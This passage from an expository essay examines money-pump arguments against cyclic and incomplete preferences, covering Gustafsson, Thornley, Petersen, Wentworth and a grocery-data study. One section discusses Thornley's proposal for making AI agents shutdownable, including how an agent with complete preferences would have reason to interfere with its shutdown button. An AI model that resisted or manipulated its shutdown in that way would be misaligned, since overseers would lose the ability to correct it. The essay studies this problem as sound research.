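She suspects that the incoherence could sometimes stay within a limited region, though she says she hasn't thought this through. She also points out that slightly incoherent people don't seem to think they are indifferent between everything.

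An inconsistency about one good can be hard to contain. Suppose an agent is careless about the price of apples only while it has more than $50, and at $50 or below it values an apple at exactly $1. A trader can pump it down to $50 using apples, then buy a loaf of the agent's bread for $2, a fair price. The agent now has $52 and is careless again, so two more rounds with the apple bring it back to $50, minus a loaf. The trader can repeat this until the bread runs out, even though the agent always prices bread correctly. A limit based on total wealth would work better. If the agent became careful whenever everything it owned was worth less than $1,000, selling bread wouldn't make it careless again, and its losses would stop there.

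Grace's conclusion also depends on the word "implicitly". Given a choice between $1 and $2, the agent would presumably take the $2. It counts as indifferent between them only if its indifference is transitive, so that being indifferent between $1 and the apple, and between the apple and $2, commits it to being indifferent between $1 and $2. Perhaps its indifference isn't transitive, in which case the agent doesn't value everything the same, even though a trader could still move it from any holding to any other through trades it considers even.

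### Differences too small to taste

The coffee drinker who cares only about taste has preferences with the same structure, since she can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that psychologists have often found such patterns and often explain them by thresholds of perception.

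The pumps that work on Mr. S. don't work on her as they stand. Suppose she has three lumps, and an exploiter asks for a few cents to go away. If she refuses, he will offer to swap her three lumps for one, and if she refuses that, for two. If she reached the last offer, she would end up with either three lumps or two, and she likes each of these at least as much as one. So she would turn down the single lump, and she has no reason to pay at the start.

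To force her into a loss, the exploiter has to break the ties with a small bonus. If she is indifferent between three lumps and two, adding a cent to the two-lump cup should make her choose it. Say she would pay up to ten cents to have three lumps instead of one. The exploiter gives her a cent to go from three lumps to two and another to go from two to one, then charges her nine cents to go back to three. She has the cup she started with and is seven cents poorer.

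Gustafsson uses the same idea to turn her preferences into a proper cycle. For example, she might prefer one lump for free to two lumps for two cents, since they taste the same and the first is cheaper. For the same reason, she would prefer two lumps for two cents to three lumps for five. But she would prefer three lumps for five cents to one lump for free, because she can taste that difference and would pay up to ten cents for it. These strict preferences form a cycle, so the Upfront pump works on her even if she plans ahead. Her margins for the three swaps are two, three and five cents, so an exploiter can get at most ten cents from her in a round, which is the amount she would pay for the only difference she can taste.

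A longer chain raises the limit. Suppose the cups run from no lumps to ten, she can taste any difference of two lumps or more, and each pair of lumps is worth ten cents to her. An exploiter could take her from ten lumps to none one lump at a time, paying her a cent each time, and then charge her just under 50 cents to go back to ten. She would lose almost 40 cents a round instead of almost eight, but a round would take eleven trades instead of three. However many lumps the exploiter adds to the chain, he makes less than five cents a trade.

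She could also protect herself by keeping a three-lump cup for comparison. She can taste the difference between one lump and three but not between two and three, so comparing each cup with the spare would let her tell one lump from two, even though those two cups taste the same to her. Gustafsson mentions this kind of indirect comparison in answer to a different objection.

A cent may not always break a tie. You might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the trip to Boston cost $1, even though you would rather have the Boston trip for free. Grace's agent may be like this, since it finds an apple as good as $1 and as good as $2. Gustafsson admits that assuming ties always break assumes part of what he wants to prove. He replies that an indifference that survives small costs behaves like a preferential gap, and that a variation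 of his pump against preferential gaps will work on it.

He also has an argument that doesn't rely on breaking ties. Suppose the coffee drinker can have one of three tickets, and a die roll determines which cup she gets.

| | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Ticket 2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
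| Ticket 3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

If the die shows 1 or 2, Ticket 1 gives her three lumps and Ticket 2 gives her one, and she prefers three. On any other roll she is indifferent between the two cups, so she should prefer Ticket 1 to Ticket 2. In the same way, she should prefer Ticket 2 to Ticket 3 and Ticket 3 to Ticket 1, which makes a cycle. Each trade gives her a one-in-three chance of a ten-cent improvement, so she would pay up to about 3.3 cents for it, and a full round would again cost her at most ten cents.

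Mongin objected to an earlier version of this argument on the grounds that people's preferences can depend on the event that decides the gamble. A rock climber is choosing between Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso for next year, and doesn't know what form he will be in. He will find all three equally dull if he is in excellent form, and equally horrendous if he is in mediocre form. He cares which one he climbs only if he is in fair form, and then he can tell two mountains apart only if their heights differ enough, so he has the coffee drinker's preferences. If his form decides the gamble, he has only one strict preference among the three tickets, which isn't enough for a cycle. Mongin concludes that the argument is valid but doesn't apply to everyone. The definitions in Gustafsson's 2022 book weaken the objection, because they include everything the agent cares about in an outcome,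 so climbing Mont Blanc in fair form is a different outcome from climbing it in mediocre form. The objection also doesn't protect the coffee drinker from the argument, unless the number on the die changes how much she likes sugar.

### Preferences too weak to pay for

Everything so far assumes that if you strictly prefer X to Y, there is some souring of X that you like less than X but still prefer to Y. Gustafsson calls this assumption Unidimensional Continuity of Preference. If losing a whole cent is too large a souring, a small chance of losing one can be used instead.

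The online post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* raises the possibility that an agent's margin of preference is too small to exploit even with a lottery. A lottery requires a physical process that produces an event with the right probability, and some probabilities are too small for anything in the universe to produce. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A by margins smaller than the value of the smallest lottery anyone could run, nobody can charge it for going around the cycle.

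Such an agent would have to be very close to indifferent. One commenter suggested that a promise to pay $1 if a cheap lottery ticket wins would be small enough for practical purposes. The post's author replied that this is just one in a billion, and that only the agent can decide how weak its preferences are. But an exploiter could ask for much less, such as a promise to pay $1 if 300 coin flips all come up heads. The chance of that is one in a number with 91 digits, and the flipping would take about an hour. If an agent won't make this promise to get A instead of B, its preference for A is hard to distinguish from indifference.

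The author concedes this, writing that the agent is "almost indistinguishable" from one that values A, B and C equally, and that you can violate the axioms "but only when it doesn't matter". The agent differs only in that it would pick A over B every time, and would go round the cycle any number of times for free. The author adds that this ignores the time and resources that trading uses. But real trades always use some, if only a second of time or a little electricity. If the agent cares about that at all, and its margins are as small as the example requires, it should refuse every real swap. If it keeps swapping, it is giving up something it cares about to end up where it began, so its margins must be larger than the example requires.

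Gustafsson also replies that the souring in his principle only has to be possible. Whether that is enough depends on what counts as possible. If it means whatever we can describe without contradiction, then a lottery too fine-grained for the universe to hold counts, and the agent is exploitable in a situation it could never be in. If it means what physics allows, the agent is safe from every pump. Gustafsson can still call the agent irrational, because he lists Unidimensional Continuity among the requirements of rationality, and an agent whose strict preferences have no margin violates it. But no money pump establishes that requirement, since every pump he builds against cyclic preferences assumes it.

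## The view that incomplete preferences can be kept without loss

Mr. S. loses money because his preferences run in a circle. Someone with a preferential gap may have no such circle, only a pair of options she can't rank, so it is less obvious why she should lose money. Suppose Nora can work as an accountant or as a musician, a choice the philosopher Elliott Thornley uses as an example. She would prefer accounting if it paid more than $75,000 a year and music if accounting paid less than $50,000. In between, she has no preference, and an extra $1,000 doesn't give her one.

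We can picture Nora as weighing the two careers in two ways. On one weighing, the musician's job is as good as accounting at $50,000, and on the other, as good as accounting at $75,000. She prefers one option to another only if it is better on both weighings. Call the accounting job A− at $59,000, A at $60,000 and A+ at $61,000, and call the musician's job B. Nora prefers A+ to A and A to A−, and she has a gap between B and each of them.

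### A loss she might take and a gain she might miss

Nora holds A. A recruiter offers to swap it for B and tells her that if she accepts, he will then offer to swap B for A−. She may take the first offer because she doesn't prefer A to B, and the second because she doesn't prefer B to A−. If she takes both, she is back in accounting, earning $1,000 a year less. Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump.

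The pump is non-forcing because Nora's preferences never require her to accept an offer. If she tossed a coin over each offer, she would keep A half the time, end up with B a quarter of the time, and lose the $1,000 a quarter of the time.

The width of the gap limits how much Nora can lose. The recruiter can lower the salary in his second offer to just over $50,000, but below that she would rather stay a musician. So she can lose almost $10,000 a year, and repeating the trades with the same two jobs gets the recruiter nothing more. If her gap ran only from $59,900 to $60,100, she could lose at most $100 a year. To take more than the gap allows, he would have to make the musician's job worse on each round as well. For instance, Nora might leave accounting at just over $50,000 for a musician's job that costs her $10,000 a year in fees, and then leave that for accounting at just over $40,000.

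Suppose the recruiter's second offer is A+ instead of A−. Nora might refuse the first offer, since she doesn't prefer B to A, and so keep A when she could have had A+. This is the single-sweetening pump, although she loses no money. Gustafsson wouldn't fault her for missing a gain, but she has still followed a dominated plan.

### Three rules for choosing across a gap

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, proposed that an agent with preference gaps should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. He had in mind a market or committee in which every member can veto a trade, and Nora's two weighings could be the two members. Under this rule she turns down B and keeps A. That protects her if the next offer would have been A−, but it costs her $1,000 a year if the next offer would have been A+. The width of the gap doesn't limit this cost, because she would still refuse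 B if taking it led to an offer of accounting at $200,000.

Thornley proposes a different rule in *There are no coherence theorems*, that an agent should never choose an option it strictly disprefers to one it turned down earlier. Nora may then swap A for B, but she won't go on to accept A−. Thornley later added a condition about the future, that she won't settle for an option while she can still get one she prefers. Both follow from what he calls the Caprice Rule. In Nora's case, it rules out a series of trades if another available series would leave her better off on one weighing and no worse off on the other, and it lets her choose freely among the rest. If taking B would give her access to A+, she has to swap A for B, and may then keep B or trade it for A+.

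The backward-looking rule never makes Nora act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows her offers in advance, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. She wouldn't do this if she preferred X to both. The rule could go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z and it excluded Y because she preferred X to Y. But then she would also prefer X to Z, so she wouldn't have turned X down.

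Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a more general rule. He starts from a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, calls Strong Maximality. An agent following it rules out every option to which it strictly prefers another, then any option it finds exactly as good as one already ruled out, and so on until no more can be ruled out.

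Petersen applies this test to plans and calls the result Dynamic Strong Maximality. A plan is permissible at a given point if it meets two conditions:

- it passes Bradley's test among the plans still open at that point;
- no other plan that passes was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

When the recruiter offers A− for B, keeping B and taking A− both meet the first condition. The second condition excludes taking A−, because the plan that led to it failed the test at the start, when Nora could have kept A. The plan of stopping at B passed. If the second offer is A+ instead, the plan of keeping A fails at the start because she prefers A+.

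| Nora's rule | Where she can end up if the second offer is A− | Where she can end up if it is A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Pick freely at each offer | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Trade only for what she strictly prefers | A | A |
| Thornley's Caprice Rule | A or B | B or A+ |
| Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | B or A+ |

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it. He calls it opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences permit but don't require doing so. Nora is unexploitable even if she is myopic and picks freely, since nothing requires her to go along with the recruiter. Under Wentworth's rule she is unexploitable but not opportunistic, and under Dynamic Strong Maximality she is both.

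Petersen's proof of this requires only that Nora's preferences satisfy what he calls Suzumura consistency, which rules out any cycle in which each option is ranked at least as high as the next and at least one is ranked strictly higher. Her preferences need not be transitive. If Nora knows all her offers, she can then choose naively. The naive Mr. S. lost money because he came to prefer something else along the way, but Nora never comes to prefer leaving her plan, and the second condition determines her choice whenever her preferences do not.

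When chance events come between the offers, Petersen also assumes that her preferences between plans stay the same over time, and that she values a plan by averaging over the ways the events could turn out. For a naive chooser, he must further assume that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it. He doesn't need that assumption for a foresighted chooser, but she does need the second condition. Petersen shows that backward induction with Bradley's test alone can leave her with less than she could have had.

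None of these rules can help Nora get a gain she doesn't know about. If she has never heard of A+, she may keep A and regret it later. Petersen points out that the same could happen to someone with complete preferences who was exactly indifferent between A and B.

### The theorems that don't mention losses

Thornley argued against a line of reasoning he found in many writings about advanced AI. The reasoning is that capable agents won't follow dominated plans, and any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to follow them, so capable agents will maximize expected utility. Writers often say that "coherence theorems" prove the second premise. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none of them proves it.

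The four conditions for coherent preferences come from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments involve losses, but they concern degrees of belief rather than preferences. Under the complete class theorem, a policy avoids domination only if it maximizes expected utility under some set of probabilities, but the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

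A critic replied with a theorem. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay for every possible switch between situations, and it never loses money overall on a series of switches that returns it to its starting point. Then its preferences can't be cyclic. The critic himself noted that giving every switch a price assumes completeness. Nora has no such price for leaving music, because what she would pay depends on which weighing she uses. Thornley added that the theorem only rules out cycles, which falls well short of showing that the agent maximizes expected utility.

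Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. But his argument against cycles that contain a strict preference doesn't, and those are the cycles that Petersen's condition excludes. So Mr. S. couldn't protect his cycle by making some of his other preferences incomplete.

### Whether she may take account of what she gave up

Gustafsson agrees that the single-souring pump doesn't force Nora to lose anything, but he thinks she has no good reason to follow a rule like Thornley's. He argues that swapping A for B and then B for A− is irrational as a series, because she ends up with A− when she could have kept A. If her beliefs and preferences are rational, at least one of the two swaps must be irrational too, since she can only act at one moment or another.

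He argues that the first swap must be the irrational one. By the second swap, A is gone, so giving it up is a sunk cost, and Nora doesn't prefer B to A−. He also argues that whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what she will do later, so the first swap is irrational even if she would go on to refuse A−. On this view, Nora shouldn't go on if one choice at the next step is a soured version of what she can have now and she doesn't prefer the other choice to what she can have now.

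Nora's caution keeps her out of the single-souring pump, but Gustafsson has another pump that exploits it. The recruiter makes up to four offers and stops when she accepts one. If she refuses them all, she keeps the accounting job at $60,000.

| Offer | What Nora gets if she accepts |
|---|---|
| First | accounting at $59,000 |
| Second | accounting at $58,000 |
| Third | the musician's job |
| Fourth | the musician's job, for a fee of $100 |

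At the fourth offer she might pay the fee or keep accounting at $60,000, since she has no preference. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her paying for a job she could have had for free, and it couldn't get her anything she prefers to having that job for free. So if she is cautious she accepts the third offer. At the second offer, then, she is choosing between accounting at $58,000 and the musician's job, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with $58,000, and it couldn't get her anything she prefers to $59,000. So she accepts $59,000, although she could have kept $60,000 by refusing every offer.

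This Precaution Money Pump is forcing for anyone who is cautious in Gustafsson's sense. As in the single-souring pump, the recruiter can take almost $10,000 a year, because the second offer must stay above $50,000. Gustafsson says a longer series with many small payments could be ruinous, provided the gaps remain as the options get worse.

Under the Caprice Rule, Nora loses nothing in this pump. She refuses the first two offers, and then takes the musician's job or keeps accounting at $60,000. If she refuses the musician's job when it is free, she won't take it for a fee. Her choice between two available jobs at the fourth offer therefore depends on a job that is no longer available, which violates Decision-Tree Separability.

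A resolute Mr. S. broke the same principle, but he had to refuse C even though he preferred it to A, whereas Nora never has to refuse anything she prefers. Gustafsson says that she may rationally choose either option at the last step, so she doesn't choose badly when she keeps her $60,000. His case against her therefore depends on the earlier steps, where he thinks she should be cautious even if she is certain she would turn down the fee. This is hard to accept, because if Nora knows that she will never take A−, swapping A for B exposes her to no danger, and there seems to be no point in calling the swap irrational. Gustafsson grants that his argument would fail if rationality required her to follow a tie-breaking rule and she was certain to follow it, but he thinks Separability shows that rationality requires no such rule.

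Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks how capable artificial agents will behave. For Thornley, it is enough that such an agent can follow the rule, that the rule never goes against the agent's preferences, and that the agent loses money without the rule.

### Whether she gains by committing in advance

Wentworth later decided that his own rule was a mistake. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better by its own original preferences if it commits to more complete ones. In their example, the two of them, John and David, choose a pizza together. David scores mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. John scores anchovy 1, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3. They receive random offers of other pizzas and accept one only if both prefer it.

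John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can be stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. Together they have the same preference pattern as Nora, with pepperoni as A+, mushroom as A and anchovy as B. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which each gives up his veto. The pair then rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so they can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni.

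The contract has to be fair to both, and whether it is depends on the offers. Suppose that a quarter of the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and the rest of the time they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. With the vetoes, they eat mushroom a quarter of the time and anchovy three quarters of the time. If both give up their vetoes, they eat anchovy a quarter of the time and pepperoni three quarters of the time. David's average score would then fall from 2.5 to 2.25, so he won't sign.

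Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. Suppose John always gives up his veto, but David gives up his with a probability of one in three. Then they eat anchovy three quarters of the time, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. David's average rises to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

They argue that such an improvement is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. If there is no such trio, the agent's preferences already fit a utility function, at least when no risk is involved. So an agent has reason to change its preferences by contract unless they fit a utility function. They present this as an intuitive argument rather than a rigorous one and list several problems with it. For example, the pair have to be short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when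 they sign, and they have to agree about which offers are likely.

Thornley replied that the argument works only against agents who use the veto rule. If the pair know that an offer of pepperoni will follow the anchovy, the Caprice Rule already makes them accept the anchovy, so the contract changes nothing. If they don't know, they miss the pepperoni without noticing, much as you might fail to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. A missed gain gives an agent no reason to change its preferences if the agent doesn't notice it.

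Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer could improve a short-sighted agent by fixing its preferences in advance, but this helps only if the designer knows which offers are likely. Suppose a short-sighted Nora must pick A or B. There is a 50 per cent chance that picking B leads to an offer of A+, and otherwise picking A leads to an offer of a better version of the music. Whether she always picks A, always picks B or tosses a coin, she misses a gain half the time. If the chance of A+ is 60 per cent, she can always pick B and miss a gain 40 per cent of the time. With foresight and the Caprice Rule, she would never miss one.

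Wentworth objected that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which offers are coming. He also suspects that the rule works well only in the small, fully known decision problems that philosophers use. Thornley answered that when Nora doesn't know what is coming, she can treat accepting B as a gamble over what might follow it, and compare that gamble with A. This extends the rule to uncertain offers, but she then needs some way of ranking gambles despite the gaps in her preferences.

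### Whether the rule fills in her preferences

A rule might stop Nora from losing money by making her act as if she had complete preferences. Petersen calls this the Trammelling Concern. Suppose Nora gives up accounting at $60,000 for music. Thornley's rule then keeps her from accepting accounting at any lower salary, so she acts as if she preferred music to accounting at $59,000. If she later turns down accounting at $70,000, she can't accept it for less than that either. After enough refusals, she would act like someone who thinks the musician's job is worth $75,000.

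Thornley accepts that this can happen, but says that it takes a wide enough range of offers, which might come only after a very long time or never. Until then, the agent can do things that no one with complete preferences would do. She could swap A for B, swap back to A, and then turn down B with a bonus of $1,000. Someone with complete preferences who made the first two swaps must find A and B equally good, so they would accept B with the bonus.

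Petersen distinguishes between what Nora's preferences permit, what they require and what she actually does. He counts her as trammelled only if repeated choices shrink the set of outcomes she may choose. If she knew every offer from the start, her choices don't shrink this set, because the rule only restricts her to outcomes that were acceptable at the outset. He compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule standing between hay and water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it prefers hay.

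Wentworth was not persuaded. He argued that an agent that picks a plan at the start and follows it will act from then on as if it had complete preferences, so all the trammelling happens at once. Petersen answered that we can infer little about an agent's next choice from a single one. If Nora picks music today and we conclude that she prefers it, we may wrongly predict what she will pick when someone else offers her the same choice tomorrow. Another critic replied that if an agent with complete preferences could have made any given series of choices, we might as well build that agent.

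Which view is right depends on what the preferential gap is for. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley 2024) proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they stay useful and let people shut them down. On this proposal, an agent with a preferential gap between being shut down now and being shut down later has no reason to use resources to bring about either. An agent with complete preferences would nearly always prefer one of them, and so would have a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

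The single-sweetening pump is a problem for this idea. Both Thornley's rule and Petersen's require an agent to give up A for B if A+ can be reached through B, even though it has no preference between A and B. If B is a state in which someone has pressed the button, the agent would steer towards that state, which its lack of preference was supposed to prevent. Petersen replied that the agent may still end up with either B or A+, and that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions on how the agent chooses between gambles. He added that he hadn't yet worked out how an agent that met all the conditions would behave.

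Surprises are harder for Petersen to handle. Suppose Nora takes B over A, thinking the matter is closed, and the recruiter then offers A−. To avoid ending up with less than she gave up, she has to refuse it, although she has a gap between A− and B. Petersen agrees that this counts as trammelling, but he proves that it is limited. If all the possible outcomes are sorted into classes, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class and no two from different classes, its choice among the best outcomes in each class stays free whatever surprises come.

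The proof requires that such classes exist, and for Nora they don't. She can compare the musician's job with accounting at $80,000, and accounting at $80,000 with accounting at $60,000, but she can't compare the musician's job with accounting at $60,000. Any gap that enough money would close has this problem, and many everyday gaps are surely like that. The theorem applies to an agent whose gap no bonus could close, which is roughly the kind of gap Thornley wants to train. The theorem gives Nora no guarantee, and a run of surprise offers could use up her whole gap.

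### Gaps and gambles

The rules so far tell Nora how to avoid a result that is certainly worse than another she could have had, but not how to compare gambles. Suppose she has A and can swap it for B. If she does, there is an even chance that she will later be able to swap B for A+, which she would do. Refusing B might seem foolish, because accepting would leave her with either B, which she doesn't like less than A, or A+, which she prefers to A.

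A critic of Thornley's argued that this makes refusing B a dominated plan. But the argument relies on a principle that causes trouble for anyone with a gap in their preferences. The principle is that you should prefer one gamble to another if the first never gives you anything you like less and sometimes gives you something you like more. Suppose a coin decides the results, and let B− be the musician's job with a $100 fee and B+ the same job with a $100 bonus.

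| Nora should prefer | to | because |
|---|---|---|
| B | B− on heads, A+ on tails | she prefers B to B− |
| B− on heads, A+ on tails | A | she prefers A+ to A |
| A | A− on heads, B+ on tails | she prefers A to A− |
| A− on heads, B+ on tails | B | she prefers B+ to B |

In each row, the other side of the coin gives her two options with a gap between them, so it doesn't count against the preference. The four preferences form a cycle, so the pumps that worked on Mr. S. would work on her. Thornley concludes that an agent with gaps should reject the principle. Nora's two weighings lead her to reject it. With its chance of A+, the gamble is worth $55,500 on one weighing and $68,000 on the other, compared with $60,000 for A, so she has a gap between the gamble and A and may refuse the gamble.

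A weaker principle avoids the cycle. Suppose one sealed envelope contains an accounting contract and another contains a musician's contract, and Nora doesn't know which is which. Someone adds $100 to the envelope on the right. Whichever contract is in each envelope, she would have no preference between them if she opened them. So according to a principle called Statewise Maximality, she may take the envelope on the left. But the right-hand envelope gives her the same even chances of accounting and music, with $100 added to each. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she should therefore prefer it. Both of Nora's weighings also put the right-hand envelope $100 ahead.

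In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proves that if preferences are incomplete and the options are rich enough, independence is incompatible with a principle he calls Negative Dominance. Under this principle, if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Anyone with complete preferences satisfies it.

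Nora's case shows how the two differ. Suppose she could also have a mixed job, playing music half the time and doing accounts the other half for $30,000. On both weighings, this job is exactly as good as a coin toss between B and A. Now suppose the accounting salary in the toss rises to $62,000. The music side is unchanged, so by independence she prefers the new toss to the old one, and therefore to the mixed job. Yet she doesn't prefer either result of the new toss to the mixed job. The mixed job is worth $55,000 on one weighing and $67,500 on the other, so she has a gap between it and accounting at $62,000, and another between it and the musician's job.

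If Nora keeps independence, she should be willing to pay up to $1,000 for the coin toss, even though she knows she won't prefer what she gets to what she gave up. This exposes her to another non-forcing pump. The recruiter charges her $500 for the toss and, however it lands, offers her the mixed job back for free. Her preferences permit her to accept in either case, and if she would accept in both, she is certain to end up back in her original job, $500 poorer. The Caprice Rule rules out that plan, so she would again be safe only because she takes account of what she gave up.

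If Nora keeps Negative Dominance instead, she has to give up independence, as Lederman does in his own theory. Gustafsson has a money pump against people who violate independence, but it assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't show what she would lose.

Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, asks whether a related puzzle about Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for quite different reasons, shows that rationality requires complete preferences. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, start instead from the fact that incomplete preferences are common in ordinary life. They would rather revise decision theory than call so many people irrational.

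### What the gap costs Nora

How much Nora loses because of her gap depends mostly on how she handles it. If she knows which offers are coming and takes account of the ones she has turned down, she loses no money. This limits her later choices but never makes her act against a preference, so by her own standards she gives up nothing. If she forgets what she has turned down, she may end up below her starting salary by as much as the width of the gap, or by more if the recruiter can make both jobs worse as he goes. If she protects herself by refusing every trade she doesn't strictly prefer, she can't lose anything she has, but she can miss a gain of any size.

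A narrow gap makes the possible loss small, as a narrow margin does for Mr. S. But his preferences require him to pay, while Nora's only permit it, so a recruiter who wants a reliable income would do better with Mr. S., even if he would pay only a cent.

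## The view that inconsistency is a matter of degree and its cost can be measured

Mr. S. and Nora are invented, so their losses can be set at any size. Economists who study shoppers have data on real purchases, and many real shoppers are slightly inconsistent. Some economists and statisticians have tried to measure how much money this inconsistency costs.

### Preferences read from a receipt

Economists often infer what people prefer from what they buy, an approach called revealed preference. If you buy one basket of goods when you could have afforded another, you reveal that you rank the one you bought at least as high. If the other basket was cheaper, you reveal a strict preference, because you paid more for the one you chose.

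Suppose apples cost $2 a pound this week and pears cost $1. Ruth buys four pounds of apples and two of pears for $10. Next week the prices are swapped, and she buys two pounds of apples and four of pears, again for $10. Each week, the other basket would have cost her only $8. She has revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other, which is inconsistent if her tastes stayed the same.

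The usual test of consistency is the generalized axiom of revealed preference. A record of purchases passes if it contains no cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one preference is strict. Ruth fails, but the test doesn't measure how badly.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure how inconsistent a consumer's choices are by how much money an exploiter could have made from them. Suppose Ruth buys one basket of fruit for $10 in the first week and a different one for $10 in the second, and each week the basket she doesn't buy is on sale for $8. An exploiter who already has the first basket could sell it to her in the first week and buy the second for $8, then sell her the second in the following week and buy back the first for $8. He would have the same fruit as before and $4 more. Ruth spent $20, so her money pump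 index (MPI), the exploiter's gain as a share of her spending, is 20 per cent.

For two purchases, with baskets x₁ and x₂ bought at prices p₁ and p₂, the formula is

MPI = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] ÷ [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂]

where p₁·x₂ means the cost of the second basket at the first week's prices. A longer chain works the same way. For each purchase, take what the shopper paid, subtract what the next basket in the chain would have cost at the same prices, add up the differences, and divide by everything she spent. The next basket after the last one is the first.

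Carl shops at the same prices. He buys 3.4 pounds of apples and 3.2 of pears in the first week, then 3.2 of apples and 3.4 of pears in the second. He spends $10 each week, when the other week's basket would have cost $9.80. The exploiter makes 40 cents on $20, so Carl's index is 2 per cent. Carl and Ruth both break the axiom, but it costs him a tenth as much.

The exploiter, whom Echenique and colleagues call a fictional character, is only a device for measuring the loss. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, point out that the same sum measures a loss that occurs without an exploiter. Ruth could have bought the same two baskets in the opposite order for $16 instead of $20.

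### Two years of groceries

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern US city. The records cover 104 weeks from June 1991 and 14 categories, such as cereal, coffee, eggs and ice cream. They combined different sizes of the same brand, and grouped the weeks into 26 four-week periods so that a household stocking up one week wouldn't look inconsistent the next.

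They found that 396 of the 494 households were inconsistent at some point. A typical household's index was about 6 per cent of its food spending, or about $12.80 on an average monthly bill of $213, and most households' indexes were under 10 per cent. Older, poorer, less educated and smaller households tended to do worse.

The index covers only the periods in which a household contradicted itself, and a typical household did so in two of the 325 possible pairs of periods. Nobody could therefore have collected $12.80 from it every month.

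Comparing just two periods was enough to catch almost all of these households, as it was with Ruth. Checking chains of three and four purchases added only one household to the 395 that had already failed. These households are rather unlike Mr. S., who holds all three preferences in his cycle at once. Nobody can strictly prefer each of two baskets to the other at the same moment, so when a household does this across two periods, either something changed in between or somebody made a mistake. Perhaps its tastes changed, it had guests, or the recorded prices were wrong.

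Echenique and colleagues used ice cream to check whether tastes changed. If people want more of it in summer, comparing summer with winter should give larger losses than comparing winter with spring. The index averaged 1.52 per cent between summer and winter and 2.16 per cent between winter and spring, which they take as evidence that tastes were stable. They note, however, that shops tend to cut the prices of goods when demand for them peaks. This could hide a change in taste, because buying more of something when it is cheaper never looks inconsistent.

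### Whether the prices could be wrong

The records contain shelf prices, but about 14 per cent of purchases were at a different price, mostly because of coupons. Echenique and colleagues therefore asked whether price errors could account for the violations.

For two purchases, the exploiter's profit is (p₁ − p₂)·(x₁ − x₂), the change in prices multiplied by the change in the basket. The researchers assume that the household chose rationally at the true prices and that an extra dollar was worth the same to it in both periods. The profit then can't be positive at the true prices, so any positive profit must come from price errors and can't exceed what those errors alone would produce. If the errors are random and we know roughly how large they are, we can estimate the largest profit they would plausibly create. A household fails the test only if the exploiter's profit is larger than that.

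They based the typical size of price errors on coupon discounts, which had a standard deviation of 1.1 cents a unit. At the usual 5 per cent level, price errors could explain every violation. Even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, they could reject rationality for only about 5 per cent of the violations. They concluded that they could not reject the hypothesis that these shoppers were rational.

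This is weaker than it sounds, because the test has low power, meaning that it often fails to detect irrationality. It compares the measured loss with the largest loss that price errors could have produced. At the true prices, a rational household's product will usually be well below zero, so errors would have to make up that difference before any loss appeared. The test ignores this difference, which makes it too easy to attribute a loss to errors. The researchers acknowledge that it rejects rationality too rarely. Assuming smaller errors partly corrects for this, but we don't know how much smaller they would have to be. The result shows that modest price errors could explain the violations, but it doesn't establish that they do.

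The test also doesn't measure how much money a household lost. Ruth lost 20 per cent and Carl lost 2 per cent, but Ruth's basket changed ten times as much as Carl's between the weeks, so an error in the price of apples would distort her figures ten times as much. Price errors with a standard deviation of about 61 cents a pound would be just enough to explain either loss.

Passing the consistency test is not strong evidence of rationality either. Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their real budgets among the products at random. In a typical run, only three or four of the 494 simulated households were inconsistent, compared with 396 of the real ones. The economist Gary Becker explained in 1962 why random choice can look rational. Someone who spends a random share of her money on apples will, on average, buy fewer apples when they cost more, because the same money buys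 less.

### When two measures disagree

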